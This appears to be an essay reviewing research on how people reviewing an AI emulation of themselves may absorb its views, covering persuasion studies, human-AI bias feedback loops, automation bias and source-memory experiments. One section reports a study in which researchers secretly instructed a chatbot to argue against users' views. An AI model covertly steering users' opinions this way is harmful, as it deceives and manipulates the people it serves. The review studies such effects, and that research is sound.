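About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers. The AI paragraphs made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale than their own paragraphs did. The distortions were smaller, but still present, when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph. The writers were happy to appear clearer and better informed, but most disliked the idea of AI making their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to do this, but the warning did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

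These choices may be reasonable, since someone might accept a little exaggeration in a paragraph that explains their view more clearly than they could. The writers also had little at stake, and Röttger and colleagues expect people to check more carefully when they have more to lose. A researcher whose colleagues will read an overconfident claim under her name has a good reason to correct it. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed afterwards, so their results only concern what people approve.

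Approval is a problematic basis for a fidelity score even in the first round. A researcher who says she would sign a text may mean that it is better than what she would have written, but fidelity is how closely it matches what she would have written. An emulation that presents her hunches as settled conclusions could therefore get a high score.

Röttger and colleagues also found that reducing the exaggeration made the text less popular. They had the model write several drafts and used a separate model to pick the one whose stance seemed closest to the writer's. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. An emulation could therefore lose approval by becoming more faithful, and a developer who trained it to maximise the researcher's approval might make it less faithful without knowing.

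### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

The best evidence that people resist AI opinions comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 American voters. Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot and paid participants to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This continued for eight weeks, while the other participants used an unmodified version. At the end, some of those who had used the unmodified version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

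The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the result by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Like the covert campaign, reviewing an emulation goes on for a long time, and nobody is openly trying to change the researcher's mind. If duration is what matters, the result is reassuring, because weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. The third of participants whose subjects gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any further.

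But the participants saw very little of the covert argument, and four in ten never saw it. On average, the chatbot mentioned basic income in two to three conversations per person, and the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words per conversation. That adds up to between 100 and 160 words in eight weeks, fewer than the 212 words in the single open conversation. A researcher who reviews ten answers of 200 words each reads 2,000 words in one round, all about her own subject. The comparison between high and low exposure is also a weak test of repetition, because the high group had about two persuasive conversations and the low group about one.

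Review resembles the open conversation in another respect, because the researcher has to pay attention. The autocomplete experiments suggest that attention matters more than openness. Williams-Ceci's assistant came with no notice that it was meant to persuade, yet it moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.49 points on a scale of the same length, and the covert campaign moved them by 0.05. The topics and questions differed, so the close match between the first two figures may be a coincidence. But in both of those cases people had to read text about the issue and respond to it, as a reviewer does.

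AI-written arguments can be very persuasive when people pay attention to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report experiments on British policy issues. AI systems changed people's minds by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI wrote much longer replies, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it supplies, and an emulation that gives a page of reasons for running an experiment would supply a lot.

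Still, 0.36 standard deviations is probably too high for a round of review. Velez and colleagues measured it immediately after a conversation whose only purpose was to change the participant's mind. In an earlier test, they paid the same pool of people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which described it favourably to some of them. This is perhaps closer to review, since the task made people attend to a slanted account that nobody had presented as an argument. The favourable account shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101, or about 60%, remained three weeks later.

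By a rough calculation, repeated reviews could shift a researcher's opinion about two and a half times as far as a single review. This assumes that she reviews her emulation every three weeks, that each review pushes the opinion 0.17 standard deviations in the same direction, and that 60% of any accumulated shift survives until the next review. Her opinion would then have moved 0.27 standard deviations after the second review, and the shift would level off at a little over 0.4 after many. Nobody has tested whether such effects add up, and they may not, because people get bored with an argument they have heard before. The effect should also weaken as her opinion approaches the emulation's, because there is less disagreement left.

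### From voters to researchers

The AI systems in these experiments pushed people in a chosen direction. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. An emulation has no assigned side, and if its mistakes are random, they will push the researcher it emulates in different directions from one round to the next. So the evidence applies best to a mistake the emulation makes consistently, such as always recommending a larger dataset.

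An emulation should usually agree with the researcher it emulates, and agreement may affect her less than disagreement. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that an AI could make them more confident. If the same is true of researchers, an emulation that repeats a researcher's opinions will not entrench them, but its mistakes may gradually make her doubt opinions that were right.

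She may also be less suspicious than the voters were, because she has little reason to suspect bias in a system meant to agree with her. Participants in the eight-week experiment rated the covertly arguing chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one. Velez and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which AI was less persuasive when people thought it was biased or had been given a short lesson in AI literacy.

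The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it. A researcher has spent years forming opinions about her field, which should make her harder to sway, but perhaps not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more.

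Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, gives examples of experts who were no harder to influence than anyone else. In one experiment, false asking prices for houses swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it. Requarth argues by analogy that an expert can spot every wrong suggestion from an AI and still not notice that her sense of which problems matter has changed. Requarth notes that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts.

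Finally, the topics were political, and no experiment can settle whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some of a researcher's opinions are easier to correct. If her emulation persuades her that a method works, she can try it, and a failure will change her mind back regardless of what she has read. Her opinions about which projects are worth doing are more like political ones. In TASTE, experienced researchers disagreed about this almost as often as they agreed. If her emulation persuades her not to run an experiment, she won't get a result that could show she was right the first time.

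## Does checking a model's outputs change the judgement of the person checking?

The experiments with writing assistants could show that people's opinions had moved, but not that they had moved towards a mistake. Diagnoses and simple visual puzzles have right answers, so experiments that use them can show this. Checking a model's answers to them is also closer to a reviewer's work, because the person looks at a case, sees the model's answer, and decides whether to agree.

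### A nurse practitioner who could predict the model

Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, runs a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, in which urine drains badly and a kidney swells. Some get better on their own and others need surgery. Rickard reads the children's ultrasounds and sends some children for a nuclear scan, which exposes them to radiation and can involve a needle and a catheter.

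She also oversaw an AI model that predicts from an ultrasound whether a kidney is obstructed. The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers collect predictions about real patients but nobody uses them to decide care. After seeing enough of its outputs, Rickard found she could anticipate how it would classify a new ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. Jethro Kwong, a urology resident, and his co-workers published the case in the journal NEJM AI as *When the Model Trains You* (2024). According to SickKids hospital's own account, *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, they attribute her improved reading of ultrasounds directly to her exposure to the model.

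The team calls this induced belief revision and describes two kinds. Data-induced belief revision comes from collecting and labelling the examples a model learns from, which can give the labeller an unconscious intuition about the cases. Model-induced belief revision comes from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs alongside its outputs, until the person can anticipate its prediction for a new case. A researcher with an emulation would be exposed to both, because she reads its answers and her corrections become its training data. Only the model-induced kind is absorption, but sorting hundreds of answers into those she would sign and those she wouldn't could also make her views tidier than they were at baseline, even if she took nothing from the emulation.

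The case is weak evidence that the model caused the fall in scans. It concerns one clinician and includes no comparison with clinicians who treated similar children without seeing the model. Three more years of practice may have made her more confident about doing without a scan. She was also helping to develop the model. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), which Rickard co-wrote, lists reducing invasive tests as one of the model's aims. A clinician who spends years on such a project might order fewer scans whatever the model predicts.

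Their paper contains two more reasons for doubt. First, the mix of patients changed, with the share of children who turned out to need surgery falling from 30% in the first silent trial to 14% in the second. Second, the original model classified every kidney in the first trial as obstructed, mainly because the new images came in a different file format. Anyone who had started to judge kidneys as the model did would have ordered more scans, not fewer. The model became worth imitating only after repairs, when it caught 97% of obstructed kidneys in the second trial and correctly cleared 54% of the others.

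A person can also learn to predict a model without coming to agree with it. The radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* describe learning where their software often goes wrong and rechecking those findings more carefully. A researcher who knows her emulation's habits might likewise become a better critic of it. Rickard's own decisions changed, however, which suggests that she did more than learn to predict the model.

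Rickard's team thought the change was good for patients, but still recommends limiting a clinician's exposure to a model, especially where one person provides most of the critical care, so that the clinician's judgement remains distinct from the model's predictions. In the silent trial, a separate group was supposed to record the predictions without the clinical team seeing them, but Rickard's two roles seem to have undone that separation. A hospital can restore it by giving the roles to different people. A researcher reviewing her own emulation can't divide the roles this way, because she is its only original and has to read its answers to review them.

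### A small bias that grew

Rickard's case had no comparison group. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments that had several, with 1,401 people in all. In the main experiment, fifty people saw sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

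The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were so inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was only 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it gave that answer every time. This is the best strategy for predicting answers that follow no pattern. Something similar could happen to an emulation. A researcher who contradicts herself fairly often, and recommends a larger dataset slightly more often than a cleaner one, might get an emulation that nearly always recommends the larger dataset. (A language model that varies its answers at random need not do this, but one that always gives its most probable answer would.)

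Fifty new people then worked alongside the network. They first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them "more sad". In each of 300 further trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They switched in about a third of the trials where they disagreed with the network. They also began to answer "more sad" more often before seeing the network's answer to the same set. The share of these first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first fifty trials to 61% in the last fifty. By then people had moved about three-quarters of the way from their own baseline to the network's rate.

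So answering first did not protect people from what they had picked up on earlier questions. However, these fifty people had not supplied the training data. An emulation would return the exaggerated bias to the people it came from, which Glickman and Sharot did not test. Those people might find it a caricature, or it might seem natural to them.

When human partners replaced the network, people's first answers did not shift, and they changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human partners were less biased than the network, answering "more sad" 55% of the time. Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person were answering "more sad" 55% of the time by the end, as were people who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both the answers and their supposed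 source contributed. Blind review would then weaken the effect without removing it, unless a researcher finds an answer that might be her own more persuasive than a stranger's, which nobody has tested.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, then saw an algorithm's answer. They worked with three algorithms in turn: one that was always right, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one that made errors of the same overall size in random directions. The overestimating algorithm raised people's estimates by about two points. In a longer version with fifty other people, their bias grew over time and averaged five points, a fifth of the algorithm's bias. The random errors caused no such shift, which fits the expectation that only an emulation's consistent mistakes will pull the researcher one way. The accurate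 algorithm made people more accurate.

People's judgements shifted proportionally much more with the faces than with the dots, perhaps partly because the faces were hard to judge. The first group was right only 63% of the time, and a guess is easier to sway than a confident judgement. If so, checking a model's outputs is less likely to shift a reviewer's judgement when she is confident than when she is unsure.

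Participants in the dots experiment misjudged how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate one as more influential than the biased one, and the biased one as no more influential than the random one, but the biased algorithm had worsened their judgements as much as the accurate one had improved them. A researcher who can list useful things she has learned from her emulation may believe that the list covers all of its influence on her.

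Seeing a model's outputs can change people's judgement even when they aren't asked to assess them. Glickman and Sharot showed people sets of pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, each for a second and a half. White men made up 85% of the pictures. When people then chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, they picked the white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before. The choices of a group that saw abstract patterns instead did not change. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of these biases lasted beyond the session.

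### Errors that outlast the advice

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, took away an AI's recommendations and looked at which errors people still made. Participants saw pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and judged whether the patient had an invented disease. The correct answer was yes if most of the cells were dark. (The colours were reversed for half of the participants.) In the second of three experiments, 99 people classified 60 samples alone, and another 100 classified them with what they believed was an AI's recommendation above each sample. The recommendations were right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

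The task was easy, and people working alone misclassified only 6% of those ten samples. People given the AI's recommendations misclassified 35%. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without help. The error rate of the group that had received recommendations fell by about half, but the group still misclassified 18% of the samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 5% in the other group.

In the third experiment, errors hardly fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Another group worked without the AI first, and its errors rose from 7% to 37% when it used the AI. Practice at doing the task correctly had not protected this group. That is discouraging for a researcher who relies on having formed her judgement before the emulation existed, though a career gives far more practice than forty tissue samples.

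In the second experiment, 58% of the people with recommendations said they had detected errors in them, and in the third, 81% of all participants did. The averages don't show whether the people who noticed the errors also went on making them. Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but their experiments can't establish that because the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one.

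The paper discusses two explanations. People who had relied on the AI's recommendations may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new way of classifying samples from the AI. Inattention should have worn off as people worked through the samples alone. It also doesn't explain how they classified a kind of sample they had never seen before.

### Copying an answer and learning a rule

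Someone who learns the rule behind a model's answer, rather than copying the answer for a single case, adopts a way of deciding that they can apply to cases the model never dealt with.

In the tissue experiments, the instructions set the dividing line at 50% dark cells. The AI labelled samples with 30% dark cells negative and samples with 40% positive, which is consistent with a lower line somewhere between the two. After the recommendations stopped, Vicente and Matute added five samples that were exactly half dark and half light. A person who had only memorised the AI's answers would have to guess on these samples, but a person who had adopted the lower line would call them positive. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias. People who had not yet worked with it classified 2.7 that way, close to the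 2.5 expected from guessing.

The instructions didn't cover half-and-half samples, and people seem to have judged them by what they had learned from the AI. Many of a researcher's questions also have no rule to settle them. For example, she has to use her own standard to decide whether an experiment is worth running, and she can't tell from the question whether that standard has changed.

Suppose a researcher reviews her emulation's answer to a question about a method for detecting deception, and the answer recommends collecting more data first. If she has only copied that answer, a colleague can avoid the problem by asking her about something else. But if she has learned to recommend more data whenever a result looks shaky, she will do so even on topics she never saw the emulation discuss. Agreement on new problems is normally the best evidence that an emulation has captured how someone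 thinks, but here some of the agreement would arise because she had learned from the emulation.

A shift in where someone draws the line is also hard to detect with a broad set of questions, because it changes only their answers to questions near the line. In the part of the second experiment done without AI help, the people who had earlier worked with the AI were still right about 94% of the time on samples that had a right answer, compared with about 98% for the others.

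Tests for rule learning can also fail to distinguish a learned rule from a habit of giving one answer, as *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out in a reanalysis of an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente. Their 289 medical students made simulated diagnoses with AI advice and later worked alone on 30 cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic criterion. In the first stage, some students saw only the advice, some also saw the AI's confidence, and some found out after each case whether they and the AI were right. Cabitza and Vicente interpret the differences between the groups as learning. But the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so a student who had only become more inclined to say "positive" would score as well as one who had worked out the criterion. Glickman and Sharot's participants may similarly have developed a habit of answering "more sad". The distinction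 hardly matters for a fidelity score, because a habit of saying yes carries over to new cases just as a rule does.

### Experienced clinicians

Most participants in the visual tasks had not done them before. Experience helps people reject wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is far more often than systems in clinical use are wrong, but perhaps no more often than an emulation would be.

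That experiment measured what experts do when they can see a wrong suggestion. Two studies of colonoscopy looked at how experts work without the AI, and the results differ. In the first, by Budzyń and co-workers in Poland (2025), 19 endoscopists began using software that marks possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reports that in the three months before the software arrived, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the software. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had assumed experienced clinicians would be less affected.

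The study compared the same clinics before and after the software arrived, with no control group, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. A heavier workload could also make doctors miss things.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were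 still using the software in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A researcher between two rounds of review is more like the Polish doctors. The experienced Norwegians also found polyps no more often with the software, so they may have largely ignored it, whereas a reviewer has to attend to the model's outputs.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether an AI's classifications affect doctors' beliefs about a drug. In one of their two experiments, 118 doctors with an average of 11 years' experience decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as much less so. The classification was meaningless and the drug did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately,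 so they could have discovered both facts. They gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

The disease was invented, so the doctors had no prior knowledge of it, and they had no particular reason to think the AI was unreliable. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may therefore have been sensible. A researcher judging work in her own field has much more knowledge to help her recognise a wrong answer.

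However, the result gives some reason to doubt that a researcher whose emulation has persuaded her that a method works will find out the truth by trying it. Each doctor tried the drug about 35 times. But they treated so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that they saw only six or seven untreated on average, and recoveries that would have happened anyway looked like successes. Doctors who gave the drug more often tended to think it worked better. A researcher who mostly runs the experiments her emulation favours would collect similarly lopsided evidence.

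## Can people tell which of their ideas came from an AI?

If a researcher knew which of her ideas had come from her emulation, she could remove them from her fresh answers before anyone compared those answers with the emulation's. What remained would still be an independent check. To do this she needs source memory, which is memory for where an idea came from rather than for the idea itself.

Many psychologists think people judge where an idea came from by what they remember about it. The review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) describes this account, called the source monitoring framework, as the most plausible. An idea remembered in a colleague's voice probably came from the colleague, and one remembered along with the effort of thinking it up was probably one's own. When such clues are missing, people go by how familiar the idea is or how easily it comes to mind. One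 result is cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own.

### Claiming other people's ideas

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the classic experiment in 1989. People sat in groups of four and took turns naming examples of categories such as sports, musical instruments and four-legged animals. Each person then wrote down the items they had contributed, followed by four new ones per category. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted by SMU, Brown's university, 75% of participants claimed at least one item that somebody else had named. When listing new items, 71% included one that another member had already given, but only 8% repeated one of their own.

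These percentages count everyone who made even one error. The error rate per item in the last task was only 9%, according to Elliman's *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (2009). Brown and Murphy also required people to fill every blank when listing their own items, so some may have written down items they knew were not theirs, as Hollins, Lange and colleagues point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016).

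Hollins and colleagues also tested whether people credit others with their own ideas. They had people take turns contributing ideas in pairs and later recall either their own or their partner's. People credited their partner with their own ideas more often than they claimed their partner's ideas as their own, and both errors became more common after a delay. So a researcher who tried to remove every idea that came from her emulation would probably remove some of her own too.

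Asking people directly where an idea came from can greatly reduce their mistakes about its source. *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) describes an earlier experiment in which small groups suggested ways to improve their university and reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to think of new suggestions, and about 20% of these repeated something from the first session. When the experimenters then showed the same people a list of ideas and asked who had suggested each one, the error rate fell to a few percent at most. People had the information but did not use it while they were trying to be inventive. A researcher writing a fresh answer is in a similar position, so she would do better to check the origin of her ideas afterwards.

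### Rating an idea and improving it

Psychologists at the University of Plymouth found that one kind of thinking makes such a check much less reliable. In the first experiment in Perfect and Stark's *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (2012), groups of students thought of unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. They then wrote three improvements to each idea in one set, and rated the ideas in another set for how easy they were to imagine and how effective they would be. A week later, they tried to recall the ideas they had come up with themselves, and were told not to guess.

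On average, students claimed as their own 1.4 of the other people's ideas that they had improved, 0.5 of those they had rated and 0.3 of those they had not gone back to. The last two figures are too close to count as different. The result was the same whether students had improved an idea for their own use or for an older person's. Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea feels much like having one, so people later mistake their memory of the effort for a memory of coming up with the idea.

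When a reviewer decides whether she would sign her emulation's answer, she is doing something close to rating an idea, which seems fairly safe. Correcting the answer seems riskier because it is close to improving an idea, and an emulation that learns from her corrections needs many of them. Repeated corrections may also make her more likely to mistake the emulation's ideas for her own, since Perfect and Stark cite an earlier study in which improving ideas twice led to as many as 13 times the usual number of false claims. Trying harder doesn't seem to help much. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead offered people money to avoid such mistakes, but according to Elliman, none of the participants earned it.

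Improving an idea made people worse at identifying whose it had been, but no more likely to offer it later as a new one. A researcher needs to be able to identify the source of the ideas she has absorbed in order to discount them.

### A week after working with a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember where ideas and text came from after working with an AI. They gave 184 people in the US and UK eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans. For each problem, participants came up with five ideas of a few words each, and later wrote one sentence to develop each idea. They worked with a chatbot on half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and alone on the rest. When working with the chatbot, they had to paste in its text, and the only change they could make was to delete parts of it.

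About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, then did the same for the wording. Fewer than one in ten had expected a memory test. The table shows how often participants correctly identified the source of the ideas and wording.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
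|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |

The last row is the closest to absorption, because participants had put an AI's idea into their own words. They identified the idea's source correctly 38% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they usually remembered the chatbot's idea as their own.

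They were also fairly confident in their answers. Their average confidence in this condition was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves, and the more confident answers were slightly less likely to be right. A researcher therefore can't solve the problem by crossing out only the ideas whose source she is unsure of.

Zindulka and colleagues suggest that attribution was least accurate for mixed authorship because an idea leaves few distinctive details in memory, and developing it in a sentence makes it feel still more like one's own. This fits the Plymouth results. Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing, and estimated that people remembered the origin of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences. When people had forgotten the origin, they tended to credit ideas to themselves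 and sentences to the AI.

The test itself may have contributed, because it showed participants the sentence but not the original idea. Participants who remembered writing a sentence could easily have assumed that the idea was theirs too. That assumption is right only when the same party came up with the idea and wrote the sentence, so the 79% for work done entirely with AI may reflect this guess more than memory. A researcher looking back at a fresh answer would be making the same guess, because the wording is her own.

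The participants also had to adopt the chatbot's ideas, whereas she can reject her emulation's. They had no reason to note where ideas came from, and she might take more care if she knew that somebody would ask. But her review lasts months, longer than the week in the study, and people make more mistakes about where ideas came from as time passes.

### Sources people never took in

Participants in that experiment had at least used the chatbot themselves. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), a University of Mannheim study, tested what people remember when they only read. The researchers told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements, each in a mock screenshot of one of six websites. Three sites carried AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three carried human-written content, like Wikipedia. In a surprise test, participants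 then had to say which site each statement had come from, or whether it was new.

Metzger and colleagues used the pattern of wrong answers to estimate how often people remembered whether an AI or a human wrote a statement. Someone who has forgotten the site but remembers that an AI wrote the statement will guess among the three AI sites, so their mistakes will mostly stay within the right category. The estimate was zero for AI-written statements and 12% for human-written ones, even though participants remembered the statements themselves well.

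The participants hardly remembered the individual websites either, so they may have ignored sources altogether, not just whether the source was an AI or a person. They also had little reason to care who wrote trivia for an imaginary quiz. Still, the result suggests that a label in the corner of the screen won't help a researcher remember later which answers came from her emulation unless she pays attention to the label.

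### What blind review takes away

Blind review guards against a real prejudice. Metzger and colleagues cite several studies in which people trusted a text less, or thought less of it, when they believed an AI had written it or helped with it. A researcher who had put a lot of work into her emulation might instead favour its answers.

But hiding the author causes a problem after the review. Suppose the researcher is judging ten of her own answers and ten of the emulation's, shuffled together. One of the emulation's answers recommends checking whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, and she decides she would sign it. Since she agrees with it and it sounds like her, she may well assume she wrote it. Six weeks later, she is answering a new question alone and the same recommendation comes to mind. If she tries to recall where it came from, she will remember either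 no source or the wrong one. Zindulka's participants had known the source of each idea and forgotten it, whereas she never knew. Her answer then goes on record as her independent view.

Blinding therefore protects her verdict but weakens her fresh answers. A label might not have stopped the recommendation from persuading her, just as labels didn't stop the political messages from persuading people. But she could still discount the emulation's ideas later, as long as she knew by then which ones they were.

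### Revealing the author after the verdict

One compromise is to let the researcher judge the answers blind and then tell her who wrote each one. Her colleague should wait to tell her until she has judged the whole batch and can no longer change her verdicts. If there were ten answers from each author and she learned who wrote each one right after judging it, she could keep count and would know who wrote the last answer before reading it.

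Telling the researcher who wrote what would give her something to remember and correct any false assumption while the answers were still fresh. She might remember it better than the Mannheim participants remembered their websites, since learning that she had just signed a machine's work would be striking, but nobody seems to have tested this. A written list of the emulation's ideas would be more dependable than her memory, because she could look up a recommendation instead of asking herself whether it feels like hers. Zindulka, in the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), recommends documenting from the start how people produce a text instead of asking them about it later.

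A list works for separate ideas but not for general habits. In experiments, Marsh and colleagues showed people made-up words that followed simple patterns, such as a shared ending, and told them to invent new ones without copying any feature of the examples. People could list the features they were supposed to avoid, but their inventions still tended to follow the patterns. Similarly, a researcher could know that her emulation always asks for more data and still do the same herself.

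Revealing who wrote each answer can bias later rounds. After ten rounds, she would have seen 200 answers with their authors' names attached, enough to learn to tell her own from her emulation's. She might notice, for example, that the emulation often ends on a caveat or never admits that a question is boring. She could then recognize its answers even with the names hidden, and any prejudice for or against the machine could return. Finding out that she had rejected three of her own answers might also make her more lenient in the next round, which would raise the emulation's score even if its answers were no better.

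Her colleague could check whether the blinding still works by asking her to guess who wrote each answer when she gives her verdict. If she is right about half the time, it does. But the conflict between blinding her and helping her remember which ideas were the emulation's can't be avoided entirely, because any feature that helps her remember can also help her recognise the emulation's next answer. Blinding matters more if the emulation is scored against her verdicts, but she needs the labels if it is scored against her fresh answers.

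### Ideas the researcher might have had herself

No published experiment appears to have tested source memory with a model trained to imitate the person using it, so the comparison between emulations and ordinary chatbots is inferred from the clues people use to identify a source. When Zindulka and colleagues asked participants how they had decided on a source, 58% mentioned writing style, and some said they had asked themselves whether they could have come up with the idea. Both clues often help people recognize an ordinary chatbot's ideas. But a good emulation writes in the researcher's style and proposes the sort of thing she would propose, so neither clue helps her much.

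Experiments with human partners support the inference. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini, in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, found that people's tendency to claim others' ideas depended on how similar the sources were. Hollins and co-workers later found that people working in pairs mixed up whose idea was whose more often when both partners were of the same sex. Their paper, *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism*, adds that such effects depend on how prominent the other source is when people try to remember. An emulation resembles its original far more than one student resembles another of the same sex. The experiment with the writing coach also showed that people feel more ownership of AI suggestions in their own style.

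Expertise could make it harder for researchers to tell their own ideas from their emulation's. One of Zindulka's participants found the ocean-plastic ideas easy to attribute, and remembered most of them as their own "because I am very knowledgeable about that topic". Attributing ideas by familiarity with the topic works tolerably well for someone who knows about one problem in eight. A researcher who did the same with her emulation's answers would claim nearly all of them as her own, because every question is about her field.

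This confusion is harmless when the emulation proposes an experiment that the researcher would have thought of anyway, because whether she later remembers the proposal as hers does not affect the fidelity score. A mistake that is far out of character should be easy to trace to the emulation, because she can tell that she would never have thought of it. The errors she is most likely to miss are ideas she would not have had but can easily imagine having.

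## What happens to the fidelity score when the original moves?

Absorption makes the fidelity score less trustworthy, to a degree that depends on how fast the original changes and whether the emulation is changing too.

### One model, two scores

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far a model's score can rise when the people who supply the reference have seen the model's output. They recruited 410 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), who made over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, the crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and decided which of twenty labels applied, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested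 labels and could accept or ignore them.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against each group's using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the group also applied, and recall is the share of the group's labels that the model also applied. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. Suppose people attach a label to 20 excerpts, a model attaches it to 30, and ten excerpts are on both lists. Precision is 10 out of 30, recall is 10 out of 20, and F1 is 0.40. If people who have seen the model's list accept ten more of its choices, their list grows to 30, the lists share 20 excerpts, and F1 rises to 0.67.

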